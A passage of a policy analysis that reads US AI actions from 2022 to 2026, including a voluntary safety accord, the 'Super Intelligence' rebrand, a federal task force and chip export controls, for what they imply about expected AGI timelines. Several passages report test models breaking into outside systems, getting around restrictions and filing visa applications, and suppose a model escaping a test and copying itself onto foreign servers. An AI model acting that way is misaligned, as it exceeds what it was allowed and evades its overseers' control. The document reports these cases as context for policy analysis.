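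Unlike Trump's June 2 executive order, which offered the government access to a model before its release to partners, the accord also covers training. The hacking incidents are enough to explain this addition, since they happened during tests, before or apart from any release, and a president with no opinion about AGI would still want companies to prevent them. Covering training would also matter a great deal to someone who expected AI to speed up AI research, because the most important model might be one that a company uses internally for months and never sells.

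The signatories gave up very little. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking the agreement, and noted that companies could apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", and that David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for future laws or regulations but sets no date or condition for them. A condition, such as AI doing half of a company's research, would have been informative because the signatories would have had to discuss how far off it was.

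### A new name for AI

On the same day, September 29, Trump signed an executive order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, except where a statute uses the older term. He also asked Congress to put the new name into law.

Parts of the order read like an announcement that superintelligence is arriving. One passage, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), describes AI's growing capabilities as "a new era of Super Intelligence". If the term has its usual meaning, this would be the shortest timeline any American president had endorsed.

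The order's definition rules out that reading. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence. Trump's January 2025 order used the same definition, which is broad enough to cover spam filters. Trump's stated reason for the change was that "artificial" made the technology seem "fake", and TechSpot reported that he had been calling for the new name before he signed the order.

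Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition of super intelligence, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). A definition based on what a system can do would be far more useful than a repeat of the existing definition of AI, which would change nothing. Officials would have to decide whether any current system met the new definition and, if none did, how close the best ones were.

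The new name makes official documents harder to interpret. Giella found that the State Department now calls Pax Silica, its program to secure the AI supply chain with allies, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". The Energy Department has announced Genesis Mission awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", although half of the 12 projects in one list still have "AI" in their names. The department is funding the same kind of scientific work as before, but someone who read only the announcement might think it had started the AGI program that the USCC wanted in 2024.

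Other people still use the word in its older sense. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" and is now Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than humans in every field, was coming soon. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had attended the Capitol forum on AGI, wrote in early December that Congress would not adopt Trump's term except for a frontier model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence." A speech about "super intelligence in 2027" could therefore refer to AI far more capable than humans or to next year's software budget.

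### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force that he calls the Super Intelligence Force because he has tried to rebrand AI, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The name is very weak evidence that the administration expects superintelligence, or has even discussed when it might arrive, since the same officials would presumably be doing the same work if Trump had preferred the term "digital intelligence".

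Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Other members include the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Trump told the group to coordinate federal work to keep the American lead in AI and to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

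The Force is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the period began on October 15, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter. That puts the deadline at February 12, 2027. Counting from the announcement would put it at February 1. Both dates are within two weeks of the deadline for the Pentagon committee's report to Congress on AGI.

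At the first meeting, members agreed to commission a separate report from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other uses of AI that can be peaceful or harmful; and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

The third topic is a change from 2016, when the White House concluded that long-term fears about superintelligent AI should have little influence on policy. The advisers could write about control without a forecast, by describing the incidents of 2026 and recommending better test environments. But they would need some estimate of future capabilities to say whether those measures will still be enough in 2028, since a method that contains today's models may not contain one that is better than its designers at finding flaws.

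Much of the Force's other early work concerned incidents. Its four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate fixes. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Clayton is to run a working group with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on the September accord. Bessent had reportedly criticized Cairncross for moving too slowly.

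Like the war games that participants at the Capitol forum recommended, a reporting system would be useful on any timeline. It could also produce better evidence about timing than the government has had so far. If companies reported every case in which a model got around a restriction, officials could see whether each new generation of models did so more often and more skillfully. They would have to allow for growth in the number of models in use and in companies' willingness to report.

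Giella also credits Clayton's group with new guidance on how companies should comply with the law when they use AI. The announcement she links to comes from a Justice Department task force with a similar name, so the Force probably didn't produce the guidance.

Clayton and Michael gave no date for AGI when the Force began its work. Clayton described the first meeting as "very good" and said it built on the accord. Vance, who joined them as a member, had not endorsed a date during 2025 either.

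The Force's members would probably have trouble agreeing on how AI will develop. Sacks had dismissed predictions of a rapid takeoff, while Bessent expected self-training models to make the leader very hard to catch. If Bessent is right, the government may have only a short time to set rules before one company or country gets too far ahead, whereas if Sacks is right, several companies will stay close together and the government can adjust as it goes. Given its membership, the Force seems most likely to recommend incident reporting and audits in its report, which it could do without choosing between the two views.

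### Trump's statements that autumn

Trump's own remarks became somewhat more cautious over the autumn, though he did not follow a straight line.

| Date | What Trump said | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 | Fears of AI destroying humanity are a "hoax" | Risk |
| September 29 | AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and he will not "stifle" it | Importance |
| October 4 | "Many say" AI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet | Importance |
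| Early November | "I don't mind guardrails", if they do not leave the country far behind China | Risk and rivalry |
| November 19 | AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation" | Risk and regulation |
| December 4 | AI "might be too super" at times, so "we have to be a little bit careful" | Risk |

Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported the two November statements. They can be reconciled, since Trump could sincerely want safety measures and still oppose laws that require them. The accord was voluntary, and he had praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" when they signed it. The condition about China also lets him reject almost any particular measure, since nobody can show in advance how much it would reduce the American lead.

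Taken literally, Trump's comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution means that AI will be transformative in the strict sense. But he did not say when, in October he attributed the comparison to what "many say", and he may have meant only that AI is very important.

The table shows that between September and December Trump moved from dismissing the most extreme risk to accepting that some risks need management, while describing AI as enormously important throughout. None of the six statements gives a year for the arrival of powerful AI. His shift on risk could reflect a belief that it is closer than he had thought, but it could as easily reflect the run of incidents, an approaching election in which voters were worried about AI, or advice from Bessent and Wiles.

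### Bans, delays and a new Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted Congress to go much further. In September they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

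The precursor list is better evidence of expected timing than the ban on superintelligence itself. A ban on superintelligence alone would have no effect until someone was about to build it, so a legislator could vote for it while believing superintelligence was fifty years away. A ban on precursors, together with a pause, would take effect at once. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the list would cover existing systems. Sanders and Casar evidently thought the danger close enough to justify very large costs now. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency", which also implies urgency without giving a date.

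In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had agreed in 2025 that the red line should be there, so the idea has at least some appeal in both parties. The ban would be hard to write into law because companies already use AI to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, and Congress would have to decide how much of that work to allow. If the limit were 50 percent, a company would have to measure its AI's share of the research, and Anthropic had relied on its own models' ratings for that.

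Amodei proposed regulating the same process without banning it. In November, he outlined a law for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

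The wait would slow fast progress much more than slow progress. Suppose a laboratory produces a much stronger model every six months and can't start on the next one until the last is available to help build it. A 90-day wait would stretch the interval to about nine months and cut the pace by a third. If AI had already shortened the interval to one month, the same wait would stretch it to four and cut the pace by three-quarters. Congress could therefore adopt the rule without settling how soon a takeoff might come, because the rule would have its largest effect only if one began.

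The wait would slow AI development more than the testing period in the order Trump refused to sign in May, because it would delay research as well as a model's release. If China did not match it, a single 90-day wait could use up at least half of the lead Bessent had estimated. Amodei's proposal makes most sense to someone who thinks losing control of AI within a few years is a greater danger than losing some of the lead.

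Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Anthropic can afford inspectors and risk assessments more easily than a new company can. But the wait would apply first to whoever had the strongest model, and in late 2026 that was often Anthropic. Even if the charge is true, Amodei could still be right about the pace of AI research. Sacks's evidence on that point dated from August 2025, before AI did much of the research.

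Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of each house.

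The election result is weak evidence of when voters or the new members expect AGI. Candidates of both parties campaigned mainly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, all of which concern AI that people already use. Transformer found that AI had probably not decided many races outside some local contests and ballot measures. The change of control may do more to produce evidence of what officials expect than to change the law. A committee with subpoena power can require officials to appear and demand internal documents, so members could ask Clayton directly what the intelligence agencies expect by 2030. Earlier committees had mostly put such questions to outside witnesses.

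### Talks with China

The United States and China first held official talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This principle applies however capable AI becomes, so they did not need to agree on what AI would be able to do or when.

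After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to hold further talks. Economic officials met in New York before Xi's state visit to Washington in September and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. During the visit, from September 23 to 25, the two sides established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round was to be held in November, according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

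ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement, which match almost word for word except for the name of the talks. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". The accounts plainly describe the same talks, which is further evidence that the American term means the same thing as "AI" and that Chinese diplomats had not agreed to negotiate about machines that surpass humanity.

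Neither passage gives a date for AGI or proposes that the two sides compare their estimates. The leaders' remarks were also about risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

The United States and China could set up a channel for reporting AI incidents without agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive. If an American model escaped from a test and began copying itself onto servers in Shanghai, officials in Washington could tell their Chinese counterparts that the escape was an accident and explain how to shut the model down. Without a channel, China might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Both governments had reason to want such a channel in September 2026, after models from several American companies had broken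 into outside systems.

The dialogue could reveal more about timing, since officials cannot discuss the risks of future systems for long without some idea of when to expect them. But they also have reasons to keep their estimates secret. An American official who admitted to expecting AGI by 2028 might encourage China to speed up, and China might not believe a denial. The rivalry continued despite the talks, and the United States tightened its chip rules again in November. Trump and Xi planned to meet twice more before the end of the year, at international summits in China and the United States.

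In *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), published on June 24, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted Trump's June directives differently from the American commentators who had argued over caution and speed. They thought the administration was still committed to fast innovation and light regulation, but that it now wanted to see more of what frontier models could do and to have more control over how companies deployed them.

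They described three stages, in which Trump first removed Biden's rules, then directed industry's resources toward national goals through the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, and in 2026 began to intervene directly through the security agencies. Their most striking example came on June 12, a week after NSPM-11, when the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 under export controls that covered foreigners inside the United States as well as everyone abroad. In response, Anthropic switched off access to both models worldwide while it negotiated. The four senators' 2024 roadmap had only raised the possibility of such controls.

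This account of the directives is persuasive because it explains why the same administration could oppose regulation and still demand so much from one company. It does not depend on a belief that AGI is near. The Fudan researchers cite Mythos as an important case in the American debate, so on their reading the US government was reacting to an ability it had already seen. They do not speak for the Chinese government. But if Chinese officials read American policy the same way, they would conclude that the United States was building up state control over a powerful technology, and would have less reason to fear an imminent attempt at superintelligence.

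The Fudan researchers worried most about a military crisis in which AI systems misread a small clash as the start of an attack before people could check. They noted that the two militaries had no established way to tell each other about AI accidents, although such arrangements exist for nuclear weapons. Three months later, Trump and Xi agreed to open the AI channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

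## What chip export controls assume about timing, 2022 to 2026

Officials rarely mentioned a date when discussing the controls on selling advanced chips to China. But the controls help the United States more in some years than in others, so an official's support for them may suggest which years that official had in mind.

### The trade-off

Controls slow Chinese AI at first, because Chinese companies have fewer and worse chips for training and running models. They also give China a strong reason to build its own chips and shield Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei from their best foreign competitor. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) described this as a debate about timelines. If transformative AI arrives in two or three years, controls could keep China from using it at scale. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have its own chip industry by then, and American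 companies will have lost sales there for little benefit.

To compare the two effects with invented numbers, suppose that without controls, China would always have 50 percent as much compute as the United States. With controls, it would have 15 percent for eight years, while it built its own industry, and 80 percent after that.

| When AI becomes decisive | China's compute without controls | China's compute with controls | Effect of controls on the US lead |
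|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 50% of the US total | 15% | 35 points wider |
| Year 12 | 50% | 80% | 30 points narrower |

If those are the only two possible dates and every point of lead is worth the same, the controls are worth having when 35*p* > 30(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of the early date. An official should therefore support the controls if they put that chance above 30/65, or about 46 percent, and oppose them if they put it lower.

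The threshold moves a long way when the figures change.

| Change to the example | Early gain | Late loss | Chance of early arrival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 30 | 46% |
| Smuggled and rented chips give China 35% in the early years, not 15% | 15 | 30 | 67% |
| China's own industry gets it to only 60% later, not 80% | 35 | 10 | 22% |
| A point of lead is worth twice as much in year 4 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
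| China would have reached 80% later even without controls | 35 | 0 | Any chance above zero |

The last row matters most for inferring what officials believe. Someone who thinks China will build its own chips whatever Washington does can support controls even if they believe early AGI is very unlikely.

The case for the controls depends on whether decisive AI arrives before China's chip industry can replace American supplies. An official who expects AGI in 2038 could therefore favor controls if they think China needs until 2045 to catch up in chips, while one who expects AGI in 2030 could oppose them if they think China will catch up by 2028.

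Since 2022, the United States has imposed export controls on both chips and the machines that make them to slow China's progress in AI. A ban on chips affects Chinese AI within a year or two, roughly the time a company needs to install new chips and train a model on them. A ban on machines can also delay China's catching up, but it takes longer to have an effect because Chinese factories must first fall behind. An official who was sure that AGI would arrive within two years would therefore have little use for a ban on machines.

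### The first controls and their military reasons

Jake Sullivan explained the thinking behind the controls at a technology conference on September 16, 2022, a few weeks before they took effect. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

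Sullivan's speech gives little sign that he saw the competition as a race to a finish line. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the three groups of technologies that would matter most "over the coming decade", and placed AI in the first group, beside microelectronics and quantum information systems. As evidence that export controls could do serious damage, he cited Russia, where he said sanctions had forced the military to use chips from dishwashers.

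He also did not say when he wanted the lead to be largest. In the invented example, controls produce the largest possible lead in year 4 but a smaller lead than free trade would in year 12, so whether they make the lead "as large as possible" depends on the year.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, required licenses to send advanced chips and certain chip-making equipment to China. It restated its reasons in a later rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It said Chinese forces could use the chips to modernize, to "improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for weapons of mass destruction, and to run mass surveillance. The bureau also expected foreign militaries to use advanced AI for faster and more accurate decisions, logistics, and autonomous systems for tasks such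 as jamming. All of these uses are possible with AI far short of AGI.

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, thinks AI mattered more than this list suggests. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes him as saying that the "real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Officials had been impressed by *scaling laws*, the finding that models improve fairly predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing time. If Miller is right, officials had a view about what produces better AI, but scaling laws don't predict when AGI will arrive.

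Sullivan's later account is close to the official one. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that the controls were originally meant to avoid giving a serious competitor an input it could use for military and intelligence advantage. He said large language models later changed officials' view of which chips belonged inside the "small yard" of restricted technology. This implies that the yard existed before officials were thinking much about such models.

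The bureau tightened the rule in October 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes new technical limits, a requirement to notify the government about some chips just below those limits, and an exemption for consumer products. Exporters also needed a license to sell controlled chips to Chinese companies' branches anywhere in the world. Brookings attributes this update to the hope of reaching superintelligence first, but cites no official to support that. Most of the changes closed loopholes in the 2022 rule, and officials would have wanted to close them whatever they thought about superintelligence.

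### The diffusion rule

The January 2025 framework, usually called the diffusion rule, is better evidence of what officials expected from frontier AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its earlier controls were based on the danger of "even small quantities" of chips reaching the wrong users. A few hundred good chips can help an army simulate a warhead but cannot train a frontier model. The new rule applied worldwide and targeted quantities large enough to train one.

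It divided countries into three groups:

- Companies in the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and Germany, could generally get chips without a license if they certified that they met certain conditions.
- China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained under the existing strict rules.
- Buyers everywhere else could get small quantities easily and larger ones up to a national allocation for 2025 to 2027. Data center operators that met strict security standards could get many more.

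The bureau also controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, so that a company could not avoid the chip limits by sending the finished model abroad.

In this explanation, the officials came as close to a timeline as they did anywhere in the chip rules. They wrote that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models "by several multiples each year" and planned to build clusters "many times larger than those that exist today" by the end of the decade. If the compute used for the largest models tripled every year, it would grow 243-fold in five years. An official who expected developers to carry out those plans and believed in scaling laws had good reason to expect very capable systems by 2030.

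But the passage describes companies' plans, and the bureau wrote only that performance improvements "may continue". One purpose of the rule was to give the government "a fuller understanding of the risks" of each generation of models before it spread around the world. That is a reason to slow the spread even if nobody knows how many generations remain before AGI. The bureau set allocations for 2025 to 2027 to give buyers predictability, so the end date is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive either.

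CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* interprets the controls as half of a strategy to reach AGI first. The other half is to build as much compute as possible in the United States. The paper estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors and that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. This interpretation fits the diffusion rule quite well, since limiting large clusters makes most sense if they are expected to matter. It fits the 2022 rule less well, because the weapons and surveillance uses the bureau named at the time need far fewer chips.

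The officials who wrote the diffusion rule also gave up less than its scope suggests. They published it five days before Biden left office and made compliance mostly due in May 2025, so the next administration would have to deal with the protests and lost sales. That May, after industry and allied governments objected, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026.

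### Selling the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, to stay within US export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it needed a license to sell the chip to China, which stopped the sales. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

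Trade is a more likely explanation than a change in AI timelines for two opposite decisions three months apart. The United States and China were negotiating over tariffs and rare earth magnets that spring and summer, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the July decision to the deal on magnets. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution soon afterwards that his main worry about the AI Action Plan was the gap between its call to deny China high-end compute and the administration's handling of the H20.

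In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The change took effect on January 15, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security moved from presuming that it would refuse such licenses to judging each application on its merits, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Applicants had to meet several conditions:

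- The processing power exported could not exceed half of what American customers received, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.
- An independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote.
- The chips could not go to military or weapons-related users, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

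The government would also take 25 percent of the sale price. Sullivan called the decision "nuts" and said the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". The decision came close to restoring the sliding scale he had abandoned in 2022, because the H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The government's 25 percent share of sales is hard to reconcile with a belief that the chips would soon decide who reached AGI. If, for example, an H200 sold for $30,000 and Chinese companies bought 100,000, the government would receive $750 million. That is a decent return on an ordinary export, but far too little for a real chance at lasting technological dominance. Trump defended the decision partly as good for American jobs and taxpayers.

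Brookings argued explicitly in February 2026 that strict controls made sense if superintelligence was close and needed the best American chips, because delaying China by a few years would then give the United States a permanent advantage. But it said that AI scaling seemed "to have hit a wall" and that Chinese companies were already producing good models, including one from Zhipu that ran entirely on domestic chips. It concluded that controls would do little except give Chinese suppliers the world's largest chip market.

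This reasoning is sound if AI progress has hit a wall. But Anthropic announced Mythos less than six weeks later, and by the end of 2026 it was no longer plausible that progress had stalled. By Brookings' own logic, continued progress strengthens the case for strict controls. Its point about Zhipu still holds, however, because an American embargo slows Chinese companies less as they become able to do more with domestic chips.

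### Denial or dependence?

David Sacks, Lutnick and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for keeping China dependent on American chips. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting them. If Chinese developers can buy decent Nvidia chips, fewer will switch to Huawei. Huawei then has less revenue and fewer demanding customers to learn from, while Nvidia has more money for its next generation of chips.

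This argument depends on a fairly long timeline. It takes years for habits to form, for Huawei to feel the loss of customers, and for Nvidia to turn its profits into better products. China's dependence is also hard to exploit in a crisis, because chips already in the country would keep working if Washington blocked further sales. A Chinese company that bought 50,000 chips in 2026 would probably still be running them in 2029. Dependence therefore gives the United States influence over what China can buy later, which is valuable in a contest that lasts until 2040 but would be nearly worthless if the contest ended in 2028.

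Sacks had dismissed AGI as overhyped, and he is one of the few officials whose stated view of timing plainly fits his preferred chip policy. But someone who only wanted American companies to sell more would have favored the same policy.

The case for denying China advanced chips is strongest if transformative AI arrives soon. Nathan Labenz told Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution that he thought controls would limit Chinese AI for as long as the shortest forecasts required, but that he was less sure what would happen if AGI had not arrived by 2030. He had seen China build a hospital in eight days and thought it might be able to build a chip industry in five years.

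Sullivan did not give a date. He said it was common sense not to hand a competitor an input for military advantage, and that Chinese technology companies' close ties to the military made it impossible to sell chips for civilian purposes only. When Labenz pressed him, he added that he wanted the United States to develop very powerful AI first and that denying China compute would help. His argument is stronger if AGI is near, but it doesn't depend on AGI being near, because better chips would help Chinese weapons designers either way.

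Labenz also thought the justification for the controls had changed. Defenders first talked about denying China advanced military uses, then about stopping it from building frontier models. By 2025 at least one prominent analyst hoped mainly that the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China. That hope assumes that both countries will have the technology and that quantity will matter for years, which suggests a long economic contest rather than a race to a single invention. It also makes the controls look more like an attempt to hold back the whole Chinese economy. Sullivan denied that this was the aim and said he did not believe the controls would deprive Chinese patients of AI doctors.

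China's behavior complicates both cases. According to Brookings, Beijing approved some H200 imports but attached conditions meant to protect its drive for self-reliance. If the Chinese government will not let its companies become dependent on American chips, selling to them brings in revenue but little influence. If China is determined to build its own chips, it will do so with or without an embargo, which also weakens the main objection to controls. The last row of the earlier table covers this situation, in which controls are worth having at almost any timeline.

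The export controls may have made China move faster. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says they "supercharged" a Chinese effort that was already decades old. It also quotes an analyst who says the controls work despite smuggling, because they make Chinese AI much more expensive to develop. Both can be true, in which case the policy's success depends on which effect matters more in the years when transformative AI might arrive.

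### Closing the gaps in 2026

After loosening limits on what Chinese companies could buy directly, the administration spent much of 2026 tightening limits on what they could get through other countries. On May 31 the bureau published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which reminded exporters that since November 2023 they had needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies even outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this requirement stayed in force when the administration stopped enforcing parts of the diffusion rule.

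The controls still left a larger gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy chips could rent them in a data center in Malaysia, for example, and train a model over the internet. The bureau had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

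A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrowed the gap considerably. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large customer between several buildings. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient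 is an American company.

Twelve million units is about what 760 H200 chips provide. That is roughly a tenth of the computing power of the GPT-4 cluster that CSIS described, which used older chips, and the clusters behind the frontier models of 2026 are far larger. If officials had wanted only to keep China from training a rival to the best American models, they could have set the limit many times higher and affected fewer data centers. The low limit suggests that they were also concerned about more ordinary uses, or expected Chinese companies to spread their work among many suppliers.

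The gap stayed open for four years, which also suggests that officials did not expect AGI soon. An official who thought in 2022 that AGI was likely by 2027 would have wanted to close it almost at once. The bureau's earlier legal position and resistance from cloud companies explain some of the delay. Even so, two administrations left the most obvious way around their policy open for most of the years when, on the shortest forecasts, closing it mattered most.

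When the Bureau of Industry and Security finally issued a rule on remote access, its stated aim was to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The title and the phrase "super intelligence (SI) chips" follow Trump's September order on terminology and refer only to chips for AI.

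A scandal probably affected the rule's timing. Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. Nvidia has since reinstated him. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the affair. But officials had been working on the rule for some time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the department answer its critics.

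One detail does suggest that beliefs about AI played a part. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, something a specialist quoted by Stan had never seen. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had said in June that self-training models would make the leader very hard to catch, and anyone who believed that would have a strong reason to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they needed to stay close. Nobody has shown that this belief was the reason, and the Treasury may have taken over the drafting because the Commerce Department was under attack.

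Congress wanted to go further, and in July lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defense bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first supported them on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval they needed to be included in the bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by December 5.

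The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it became law in January 2027, the ban would last until at least July 2028. An 18-month ban makes the most sense to someone who thinks those months could be decisive, and it gives China less reason to rebuild its chip industry than a permanent ban would. But legislators also choose short bans because they are easier to pass and can be renewed. The act's champion, Senator Jim Banks, wrote to the Pentagon in March that nobody knew whether AI would progress rapidly or slowly.

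### Explanations that need no AGI

Military uses, trade, revenue and smuggling explain most of what is in these decisions, so the decisions are weak evidence of when the government expected transformative AI to arrive.

| Decision | Explanation without AGI | What is left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 controls | Weapons design, military planning and surveillance | Very little |
| October 2023 update | Evasion of the 2022 limits | Very little |
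| January 2025 diffusion rule | Smuggling through other countries | Why the limits centered on clusters large enough for frontier training |
| 2025 reversals on the H20 | Trade talks and Nvidia's revenue | Very little |
| H200 sales | Revenue and market share | Why exports could not exceed half of American volumes |
| November 2026 rule | Evasion, and the Nvidia scandal | Why the Treasury wrote it |
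| AI Overwatch Act | Rivalry with China and distrust of the H200 decision | Why the ban could end after 18 months |

The diffusion rule is the only one of the chip controls that is hard to explain without a belief about AI's future. It must have rested on the belief that the next few generations of frontier models would be important enough to justify licensing chip sales to most of the world. That belief need not have included AGI in that time, since a model that helped amateurs build biological weapons would have been reason enough.

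The cap on H200 exports probably reflects a desire to keep American customers supplied and the United States comfortably ahead, which an official might want in any year. If the cap were the only limit and China bought the maximum, China would add half as much compute as the United States each year, the same ratio as in the invented example without controls. It would be strange for an official who expected compute to decide everything by 2029 to accept that ratio on purpose.

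Loosening the controls is also weak evidence that officials expected a long timeline. The administration that approved the H200 sales also included Bessent, and Trump could have approved them for a trade deal without considering when AGI would arrive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that both administrations treated advanced chips as a prize to withhold or trade away, and that neither had "fully grappled with AI trajectories beyond current capability". If so, officials may never have made the comparison in the invented example. They could have supported or opposed each rule for other reasons, without anyone in the government estimating the chance that AI would become decisive before China could make its own chips.

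## What official forecasts and budgets assume

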